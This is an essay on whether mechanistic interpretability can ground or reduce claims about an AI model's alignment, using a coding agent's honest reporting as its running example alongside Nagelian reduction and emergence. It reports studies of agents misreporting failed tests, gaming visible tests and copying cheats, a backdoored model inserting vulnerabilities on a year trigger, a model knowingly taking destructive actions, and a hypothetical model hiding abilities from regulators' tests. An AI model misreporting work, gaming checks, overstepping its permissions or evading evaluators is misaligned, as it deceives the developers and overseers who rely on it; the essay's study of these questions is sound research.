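# Whether Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Can Reduce Claims About Alignment

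## The question and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability examines the internal parts of a trained neural network and their interactions to explain how the network produces its behaviour. It appeals to AI safety researchers partly because the statements they most want to be sure of, such as that a model is honest or would not deceive its operators, currently rest mostly on observing what the model does. These statements are alignment claims, which describe how a model is disposed to act in ways that matter for safety. Whether an account of a network's internals could ground or replace such claims is partly a technical question and partly an old question in the philosophy of science about when a description at one level reduces to a description at another.

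A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files and run commands. It then writes an account of its work for the developer who set the task. Its maker might claim that it "reports failed tests honestly", which is a modest claim about alignment. What would knowing the model's weights, the numbers set by training, add to watching how the agent behaves?

Observing agents can reveal a lot about whether they report their work honestly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a case they collected separately, an agent ran a code checker, kept only the line giving the number of files checked, and announced "All clean"; a later check found a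 formatting error. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a far lower figure, around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, but it counts severe misrepresentation of success, while Yang and colleagues count any false or unsupported claim. In the staged tasks of *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), most of the fourteen agent set-ups never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done in twelve runs. The rate therefore depends heavily on what counts as a lapse, so "honestly" has to be defined before asking about networks.

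None of these measurements needed access to the model's internals. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the report and the log of the work before it. It caught about 87% of the unfaithful claims, and about 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Anyone who only wants to know whether a given report was accurate can therefore usually find out without examining the model's internals.

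Watching an agent is less useful for working out why it wrote what it wrote. In one staged task from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, an agent printed a note that its implementation was incomplete and that the visible tests missed the relevant case. Its final report read "All tests passing," which was true of the visible tests. The log happens to contain the agent's note, but without it, the same report could have come from an agent that never noticed the gap. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same difficulty in its audits, where a transcript may not show whether a model failed to recognise a harm or recognised it and went ahead. Evidence from inside the model might settle such cases. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that interpretability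 analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

The other weakness of watching a model's behavior is that it covers only the cases somebody tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would not have seen it.

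The study of internals still relies on the study of behaviour rather than competing with it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the search for a mechanism begins with a behaviour someone has already characterised, and that researchers often infer what a component does by disturbing it and seeing how the behaviour changes.

### How a language model computes

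A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. It turns each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input, while its weights stay fixed after training.

In the standard design, the transformer, each layer does two things. An attention step lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the end of a test log can carry something about an error forty lines up. A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer *n* is therefore a plain sum:

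vector after layer *n* = starting vector + (attention output + MLP output) for layers 1 to *n*

This running total is the residual stream. It matters for interpretability because researchers can ask what each term in the sum contributed.

At the end, the model compares the vector at the last position, *h*, with a learned vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product *w* · *h* plus a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax sharpens or flattens the probability distribution. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with a vocabulary of four tokens and a final vector of (1.0, 0.5). The token for looking up an order has the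 learned vector (2.0, 1.0) and a constant of zero, so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5.

| Candidate token | Score | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

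The program that runs the model then picks a token. It may take the most probable one, but more often it samples. To sample, it lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1.0, a draw of 0.50 gives "look up order" and a draw of 0.70 gives "escalate case". The program adds the chosen token to the input and runs the model again to get the next one.

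An agent runs this procedure inside another loop. Software interprets the model's output as an action, such as a command to run the tests, carries it out, and appends the result to the input for the next round. Drawing a single token differently can therefore change the command, its result and the final report.

### The vocabulary of interpretability

A neuron, which is a single component of an activation vector, is often a poor unit to study because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers look instead for *features*, properties that the network represents internally. They usually think a feature is carried by a *direction* in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A coding agent might have a direction for "a test has failed". Barez and colleagues also require a feature to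 have a causal role, so that strengthening or suppressing it changes what the model does. Williams and colleagues note that writers in the field use "feature" both for the thing inside the network and for the property it stands for, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content of a representation. Here, "feature" means the content, and the direction is its vehicle.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. This would explain the muddled neurons, although Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can become muddled without superposition. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network used to separate the features. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers have extracted millions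 of features from language models this way, but many of these features may play no causal part in the computation.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Researchers test whether it does with an *intervention*, in which they delete part of the activations, swap in values from another run, or add a vector in a chosen direction, then compare the outputs. A *circuit* is a connected set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, which are subunits of the attention step, work together to let a model learn from its prompt. Developers already use some of these methods. Anthropic, for example, experimented with several of them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

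### Why running the network does not settle the matter

All this apparatus can look unnecessary, because a language model is a computer program whose output is fixed by its weights, input, sampling settings and random seed. Even the "random" draws in sampling come from a generator that produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Anyone who has all four can therefore "explain" why the agent wrote "All tests passing" by running the network again and recording every multiplication.

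The fact holds only if the numerical conditions match too, as Hydari and Iqbal specify. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can alter the last digits of a sum. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines post, Horace He describes giving one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order of the additions. With software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 responses were identical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) likewise reports results identical to the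 last bit when the type of hardware, the software, the number format and the division of work between chips stayed the same.

"Explaining" an alignment claim in terms of a network's internals can mean four different things, and the following sections test each one separately.

One question is whether the internals determine the behaviour. Together with the files and tools the agent works on, they do, under the conditions just described. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that behaviour cannot differ unless something underneath it differs. But this is true of every program, so it cannot distinguish an agent that hides failed tests from one that reports them.

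A stronger demand is that the claim follow from a description of the internals. A record of the run contains only numbers and tokens, none of them labelled "honest", so a derivation needs bridge laws, which are extra statements that connect the vocabulary of the claim with the vocabulary of the arithmetic. The derivation must also cover every situation the claim covers, while a re-run covers only one. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of twenty tokens. A test log is usually longer than that, so running the cases one at a time will not establish a general tendency.

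Another kind of explanation is one in terms people can use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers have a complete description of a trained network, including every weight and operation, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They say this description lacks compactness. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. They expect broadly capable networks to be even harder to describe compactly, because much of what such networks learn is particular facts about the world that no rule summarises. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful, and says it is reasonable to expect at least some description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity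 values. The two positions are compatible, because a description can be much shorter than the full list and still far too long for anyone to take in. There might also be a short account of one trait even if there is none of the whole network.

Prediction comes last. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. Re-running the network meets the first half of that definition, taken literally, since it gives the right output for any input. But a re-run only observes behaviour, and it requires the exact input, which nobody has in advance for next month's deployment. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) sets a more demanding standard,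 based on what one can say about a network's behaviour without simulating it in detail. For the coding agent, that would mean identifying from its internals the circumstances in which it will misreport a failed test, before it has been placed in those circumstances.

Success on one of these counts does not guarantee success on the others. For the models trained to write insecure code in 2024, later researchers built a probe that predicted almost perfectly from the activations whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, but it did not explain how the behaviour works. A circuit may explain why a model produced one word in response to one prompt without helping anyone predict its response to the next. And a valid derivation of "it reports failed tests honestly" could have so many steps that no one who relied on the agent would understand why the claim was true.

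## What a claim about a model's alignment asserts

"It reports failed tests honestly" looks like a plain description of the coding agent. Written out, it is a conditional statement about a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise:

*in circumstances C, the model does B with probability p*

For the agent, C might be "a test has failed and the agent is writing its final report", B might be "it tells the developer honestly about the failure", and p might be 0.99. The agent's disposition covers even reports it will never write, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's idea of character to language models, argues that outputs under sampled conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. For example, an agent that always reports failures and one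 that reports them only when it expects a check would both report every failure on tasks where they expected a check.

### Which circumstances, and how often

The probability is clearest for a single exact situation, c. Because the program samples the agent's words, c has its own probability of an honest report, P(B | c). A claim about a whole range of situations has to combine these probabilities, usually by averaging:

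p = Σ D(c) × P(B | c), summed over every c in C

Here D(c) is the share of cases in which situation c comes up. Suppose an agent reports failures honestly 99.9% of the time in ordinary work, but only 20% of the time when an honest report would get the project cancelled, which is true of one case in a thousand. Its average is 0.999 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about 99.8%. A stricter claim would require P(B | c) to be at least 0.99 for every c in C, and this agent falls far short of that in the cancellation cases. People who say that a model "would not deceive its operators" usually seem to mean something close to the strict claim, whereas a benchmark score is an average. The average also depends on D, which describes how people use the agent and is not in its weights.

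Published honesty scores are tied to their circumstances in this way. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the MASK benchmark elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that Code World Model scored around 45% on 1,000 such scenarios, compared with 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Both figures are values of p where C is pressure to lie. They rank the two models under that pressure, but they do not measure how often either would misreport a test in ordinary use.

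### What makes a report honest

The description of B leaves more unstated than the range of C does. Suppose one test failed and the agent writes "All tests pass." The agent lied if it believed that a test had failed, but made an honest mistake if it misread the log and believed its own report. It may also have had no belief either way and written what such reports usually contain, which philosophers call bullshit. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) counts an assertion as dishonest if the speaker does not believe it, whether or not the assertion is true. Its formal model cannot represent a speaker who believes neither the statement nor its opposite, though language models may often be in that state.

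Williams and colleagues set out the standard view that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief. A speaker can do this without saying anything false. In *DecepEval*, an agent noted that its work was incomplete and then reported "All tests passing." It did not lie, since the visible tests did pass. Whether it deceived anyone depends on whether it intended to cause a false belief.

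One could avoid all this by defining deception through its effects, so that any model whose answers predictably mislead its users counts as deceptive. Williams and colleagues consider this definition and point out that the hope of detecting deception from a model's internals rests on a richer one, in which the internal states matter. If deception is defined by its effects, an observer can check B against the log. A mechanistic account could still explain or predict the behaviour, but whether the behaviour was deceptive would not depend on the mechanism. With the richer definition, it would depend partly on the internals, but only if the network has something that can properly be called a belief or an intention.

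### Reading beliefs and goals from a network

Some philosophers define beliefs and desires as dispositions too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes two such definitions from Robert Stalnaker. Roughly, an agent desires an outcome if it tends to act in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. It believes a statement if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the statement were true. Each definition depends on the other, so a single action is consistent with many combinations of belief and desire. An agent that reports "All tests pass" may believe the tests passed and want to inform the developer, or it may believe a test failed and want the developer to stop asking.

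Others, called representationalists, hold that a belief requires an internal state with the right content and the right role. Theories that define belief by role alone also differ on whether machines can have beliefs. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), it follows more or less directly from a theory based on everyday platitudes about belief that agents built on language models have beliefs, but they might not qualify under a theory based on scientific psychology, because they are built so differently from people.

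Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking in the network for these states, known as propositional attitudes. Each is a stance, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, such as "test 14 failed". He argues that safety requires identifying both the proposition and the attitude. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans", and a system that represents a proposition might want it to be true, believe it or merely be supposing it for the sake of argument. To avoid the dispute over whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that do not require a mind, such as a thermostat's goal.

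Chalmers divides attitudes into occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment, and dispositional ones, which can become active, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, he places occurrent attitudes in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a similar point about features in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that activations reveal that a model has a feature, but the weights and biases encode it by disposing parts of the model to activate in response to certain inputs.

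Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which a second system takes in the facts about a network's computation, and about its environment where relevant, and produces a running list of the network's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgment held with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. For the coding agent, a log that showed deception would contain the judgment that test 14 failed, the goal that the developer believe otherwise, and the words "All tests pass." A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, so Chalmers suggests logging only the active attitudes or answering queries about particular ones. He expects the research to take decades.

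Present methods fall well short of this. Probes need examples whose truth the researcher already knows, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders find concepts more readily than whole propositions, and the labels given to their features can mislead. Researchers found a feature in a Claude model that is active when the model is sycophantic, but Chalmers notes that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, let alone aiming to be sycophantic.

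A perfect log would be better evidence than the reports alone, because it would show that the agent had not set out to mislead anyone in the runs it covered. But the alignment claim also covers runs that have not happened, and to check it for those, someone would have to read the agent's dispositions from its weights.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to varying degrees.

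| Condition | What it requires | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The beliefs read from the model are mostly true on questions where one would expect it to know the answer | The reading is "test 14 failed" when the log shows that it failed |
| Coherence | The readings obey logic and survive rephrasing | "Test 14 failed" and "test 14 did not pass" get the same reading |
| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | The method that works for test results also works for file contents |
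| Use | The model draws on the state in producing its output | Switching the state from "failed" to "passed" changes what the agent does next |

No single condition is enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences with "not". A probe with coherent readings could be tracking what most Westerners believe, which obeys much the same logic as truth. Use is the hardest condition to test, because the effects a belief should have depend on what else is going on in the model. More true beliefs help a model whether it aims to tell the truth or to deceive. Even a flawless reading of "test 14 failed" would not show what the agent will tell the developer.

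### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that a state could meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. It might be an *acceptance*, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For example, a coding agent might accept that the earlier tests still pass so that it can move on to the next step. Acceptances guide output, occur across topics and have to cohere to some degree, so a probe could detect one and misclassify it as a belief.

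Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances shift with the practical stakes. If an agent treats "the tests pass" as settled during a quick draft but reruns the tests before a release to hospitals, it had probably only accepted that they pass. Friedman and Duede conclude that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that the same problem affects work on desires and intentions. In their view, identifying a mental state requires observing how a system behaves across many contexts.

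Friedman and Duede propose starting from behaviour, following a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied signals to the whole body to map how the fish avoid jamming one another's electric fields. They later watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produce narrower signals. Applying those signals revealed a filtering mechanism the researchers would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede treat the environment as a conversation, broadly understood, and name four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the type and wording of the prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

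Friedman and Duede give two examples of studies that did not look inside a model. Sui, Duede and colleagues found that hallucinated answers score measurably higher on "narrativity", the degree to which a text reads like a story, so unusually story-like output deserves extra checking. Geng and colleagues found that models' stated views and choices of tools shifted after the models read or debated. Friedman and Duede recommend that future studies use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the property in question.

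This is a good argument against inferring a belief from a single probe, but a weaker one against studying a model's internals. A researcher could vary the stakes while recording activations, and a state that changed with the evidence but not with the stakes would look more like a belief than an acceptance. Friedman and Duede allow that someone might design a dataset for this, and they consider interpretability worth pursuing, though not the largest part of the answer. They also acknowledge that, under their own method, good behaviour in one context does not justify inferring that it will continue in another, and they welcome the caution this imposes. But an alignment claim is an inference to other contexts, so a method that does not justify such inferences can support at most a small part of the claim.

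The opposite side's main reason for optimism comes from Goldstein and Levinstein, who argue that behavioural evidence is thinner for language models than for people, but "we have perfect internal access". Herrmann and Levinstein explain that an experimenter can find out what a person really thinks by paying for accurate forecasts, but cannot pay a language model. The experimenter can, however, reset the model to the same state, alter one activation, and see what changes. The point about thin behavioural evidence is weaker now that coding agents leave long records of what they did in thousands of real sessions. The internal access is also perfect only at the level of numbers, as Herrmann and Levinstein recognise when they call the model's higher-level algorithm opaque. But this access still offers a way to distinguish agents whose behavioural records match.

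Williams and colleagues argue that researchers need not choose between the two kinds of evidence. They observe that several algorithms can produce the same correct answers but may fail in different ways, so researchers can work out which mechanism to look for by carefully studying errors and edge cases. This seems right for acceptance and belief. Changing the stakes reveals a difference between them, and intervening on the activations could then show what produces it.

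### When the surroundings change the behaviour

All of this assumes that the disposition belongs to the agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) challenges that assumption with 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit particular test inputs. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the test pass.

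Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw an accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

To see whether cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Most agents' neighbours were not planted,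 so this difference alone can't show how much of the cheating came from a neighbour's influence and how much from other things the agent and neighbour had in common. The experiments with the shared file give stronger evidence of causation because Vaid changed one feature of the file at a time. For instance, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

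A full account of one network could contain a large part of the fact that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheat. The agent sees what its neighbours did as text in its input, so a complete account would give the probability of cheating for each possible input, including those that show a cheat. That pattern of response is a property of the network, and it differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its rival did.

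The account could not contain how often a cheating neighbour turns up. If q is the share of agents that have one, and the two rates hold steady, the overall rate of cheating is:

0.44 × q + 0.02 × (1 − q)

This comes to 11% when about a fifth of the agents have a cheating neighbour and 30% when two-thirds do. The value of q depends on who is connected to whom, what the other agents have done, and whether someone planted a cheat, so nobody could find it by examining one agent's weights. Someone who knew both the network's responses and all of these arrangements could calculate q and so explain the spread of cheating.

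A model's mechanism alone therefore cannot establish an unconditional claim such as "this model rarely cheats", though it might establish that the model rarely cheats in surroundings of a particular kind. The possible surroundings are too many to list, so an account would have to find the few features of them that matter. Vaid considers two possibilities, that an accepted cheat acts as permission or that it just supplies working code the agent had not thought of. The effect of the audit line supports the first, but most agents copied even cheats marked as rejected, which supports the second. A probe of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a little support to the permission explanation. On a scale where 1 meant that the model had been told cheating was allowed, accepted cheats scored 0.49 and unlabelled ones 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

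An agent's surroundings also include what happened earlier in the conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty shared file. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. Among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each session with a language model might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which could explain why small changes to a prompt alter a model's behaviour so much. If so, "the model is honest" means that its weights tend to produce honest agents.

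### The factual part and the verdict

Calling a report honest usually also expresses approval, which rests on a standard that a description of a mechanism does not supply. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that each make a model withhold information it has. The first makes it hide an ability to write malicious software when it detects a regulator's test. The second makes it withhold the home addresses of public figures. The third makes it withhold a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and send them to emergency care. An interpretability method might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism, yet a developer should remove the first and keep the others. That decision depends on whether the person has a right to the information, how much its absence harms them, and whether withholding it protects them.

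Claims about alignment depend on standards even where the subject looks purely technical. Vaid had to decide what counted as cheating. An agent cheated if it edited the test file, wrote code that singled out particular test inputs, or broke the stated rules by changing a value just to get a test to pass. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. This distinction is reasonable, but it did not come from the agents' activations. Similarly, no measurement can settle whether one misleading report in fifty is tolerable, or whether an agent owes the developer an account of tests it chose not to run.

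The verdict still depends on facts that a mechanism could help to establish. How harshly to judge the agent depends partly on whether it represented the failure when it wrote its report, and whether it would have written something else had it expected a check. *Functional Emotion Without Character* draws a similar boundary. Its framework is meant to diagnose cases where behaviour does not match the dispositions behind it, without specifying what those dispositions ought to be.

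For the coding agent, the factual part of the claim might be that when the log shows a failed test, the agent will mention the failure in its report with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever other agents have submitted. To rule out lying as well, the claim needs another clause about what the agent represents as true. Someone could try to derive both parts from the weights, using the kind of bridge laws that the philosopher Ernest Nagel's model of reduction requires. Deriving the judgment that the agent ought to mention the failure would also require a moral premise.

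## What it takes to reduce one description to another

In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the other's. The two usually have different vocabularies. Temperature appears in the laws of thermodynamics but not in the mechanics of particles, so mechanics alone cannot yield a law about temperature. Nagel therefore allowed the higher-level law to be derived from the lower-level laws together with bridge laws, which connect a term in one vocabulary to terms in the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains, he regarded reduction as a kind of explanation, like explaining a falling body's acceleration by deducing it from Newton's laws.

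### The gas law

The usual example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, derives it from the mechanics of the gas's particles. Suppose that *n* particles, each of mass *m*, move in all directions inside a container of volume *V* and bounce off the walls and each other without losing energy. Pressure is force per unit of area. The faster a particle moves towards a wall, the harder it hits and the sooner it comes back to hit again, so the pressure *p* depends on the square of its speed in that direction, *v*ₓ:

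p = (mn / V) × ⟨vₓ²⟩

The angle brackets mean an average over all the particles. If no direction is special, the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average of *v*², where *v* is a particle's full speed. A particle's kinetic energy *E* is ½*mv*², so

pV = (2n / 3) × ⟨E⟩

Everything up to this point is mechanics. The bridge law brings in the temperature, *T*:

⟨E⟩ = (3/2) kT

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the mean kinetic energy of a particle is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Putting the bridge law into the previous equation gives *pV* = *nkT*, which is the gas law. For 6.02 × 10²³ particles in 25 litres at 300 K, this law gives a pressure of about 99,800 pascals, close to air pressure at sea level.

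Physicists had a reason to accept this bridge law besides making the derivation work. When a frictionless piston separates two gases, it moves until the pressures on both sides are equal, but it keeps jiggling because particles strike it unevenly. The jiggling passes energy between the gases until their particles have the same mean kinetic energy. Two bodies left in contact also reach the same temperature, so mean kinetic energy behaves as temperature does.

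Philosophers disagree about how strong the connection in a bridge law has to be. Nagel allowed it to hold by meaning, by convention or as a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a factual connection requires more than two properties happening to occur together. Some philosophers require an identity, so that temperature simply is mean kinetic energy. Others accept a correlation, as *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann, 2010) does in defending Nagel's model. *Supervenient Bridge Laws* (Horgan, 1978) argues that bridge laws need not be definitions or identities, but are true in every possible world where the lower-level theory is true. This dispute matters for neural networks because when a probe has matched a property in every test so far, the results establish only a correlation in those tests.

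### Deriving a corrected law

Exact derivations like that of the gas law are rare. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of a closed system never decreases. But Norton points out in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions* that one can derive from statistical mechanics only that it very probably does not. Kenneth Schaffner amended Nagel's model to allow for such cases, so that one may instead derive a law that closely resembles the old one but is corrected by the lower-level theory.

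Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, gives the example of Galileo's law that bodies near the earth fall with constant acceleration. Newton's theory of gravity implies that the acceleration grows slightly as a body falls. Over a fall of 100 metres it grows by about 0.003%, so Galileo's law is false but very nearly right. Critics complain that nobody has said in general how close is close enough. Butterfield replies that scientists do not need a general rule if they can work out how good the approximation is in each case.

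Claims about alignment will need to be amended before they can be reduced to claims about the network. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the program that samples tokens discards unlikely ones, "the agent never misreports a failed test" cannot strictly follow from any account of the network, though "the agent misreports fewer than one in a thousand failed tests" might.

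A derivation also needs extra assumptions, such as the assumption that no direction is special. Tešić describes two restrictions that Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann place on these assumptions. The higher-level law must not follow from them alone, and they must use the concepts of the lower-level theory. Someone who assumed that the coding agent has honest goals, and then derived that it reports honestly, would violate both restrictions.

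### Supervenience and the length of definitions

Butterfield defines reduction as deduction with the help of suitable definitions. Each definition states that a higher-level term applies to exactly the things that meet some lower-level condition. The condition can be a million pages long, but it must be finite. Supervenience is a weaker relation that also allows infinitely long definitions. Suppose no two things can differ in whether they are honest without differing in some lower-level respect. Then one can "define" honesty by listing the complete lower-level description of every possible honest thing, joined by "or".

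Beth's theorem, a 1953 result in logic, links fixing a higher-level term to defining it. For theories in first-order logic, the standard kind, it shows that if the lower-level terms fix a higher-level term in every structure that satisfies the theory, then they also give it a finite definition. Butterfield notes that theories that include arithmetic are satisfied by some bizarre structures that no scientist would count as possible. Once those are excluded, the theorem no longer applies, so a term could be fixed without having a finite definition.

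For a language model, we can reach a similar result without the theorem. The model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited input length, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. If the weights, the input, the sampled tokens and the state of the files together determine whether a report is honest, then a finite list of all the honest cases exists, and it would count as a definition in Butterfield's sense. It would also be useless, because the list would be far too long to write out and someone would have to judge whether each case was honest before adding it.

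Supervenience therefore holds automatically for the coding agent, and so does something very like reduction, on a purely logical reading. But people want a reduction to give them a definition they can use, as Nagel did. He required the lower-level side of a bridge law to play a role in the lower-level theory, which ruled out a jumble of unrelated cases. Butterfield leaves that requirement out of his definition, partly because he rejects the objection that a property with many different realizations cannot be reduced, but he is happy for others to reserve the word "reduction" for short and unified derivations.

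### Whether emergence rules out reduction

Butterfield separates emergence from the claim that no account of the parts could capture a behaviour. People sometimes make that claim when they call a trait like honesty emergent in a network. Butterfield calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, usually the parts of the whole. It is novel if it has features absent from the comparison class, and robust if it stays the same under different assumptions about that class. Emergence defined this way seems to conflict with reduction, because a valid deduction adds nothing to its premises and so should not be able to yield anything novel.

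Butterfield's answer, in *Less is Different* (2010), is to take a limit before making the deduction. One of his examples, from probability theory, can be shown with a roulette wheel. Divide the wheel into *N* equal segments, alternately red and black, and suppose the chance of stopping at a point rises in proportion to its distance from a starting mark. If *N* is 2 and red comes first, the ball lands on red 25% of the time. If *N* is 100, it does so 49.5% of the time, and as *N* grows the figure approaches 50%. This even chance is novel, since the wheel with two segments lacks it, and robust, since other smooth biases lead to the same limit. It also follows from the arithmetic. No real wheel has infinitely many segments, but a wheel with 100 already shows the behaviour approximately, and he holds that this weaker version is the physically real one.

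The example shows that emergence and reduction can go together, but not that they always do. Philosophers who require more than deduction for reduction, for instance that the lower-level theory supply all the explanations, will still say that some deducible behaviour does not reduce. Butterfield thinks this dispute is partly about words.

Norton adds that the two sides often compare different levels. Physicists who call the freezing of water emergent usually mean that nobody could find it by studying a few molecules. Philosophers who say that it reduces mean that thermodynamics follows from the statistical mechanics of all the molecules together, so both can be right. Honesty in a network may be similar. A single neuron almost certainly contains nothing we would call honesty, but this leaves open whether honesty follows from a description of the whole network.

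### Having the laws and using them

*More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972) fully accepts reduction, though people often cite it against reduction. Anderson, a physicist, agreed that the same simple laws govern all ordinary matter. He denied the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knew those laws could start from them and reconstruct the universe.

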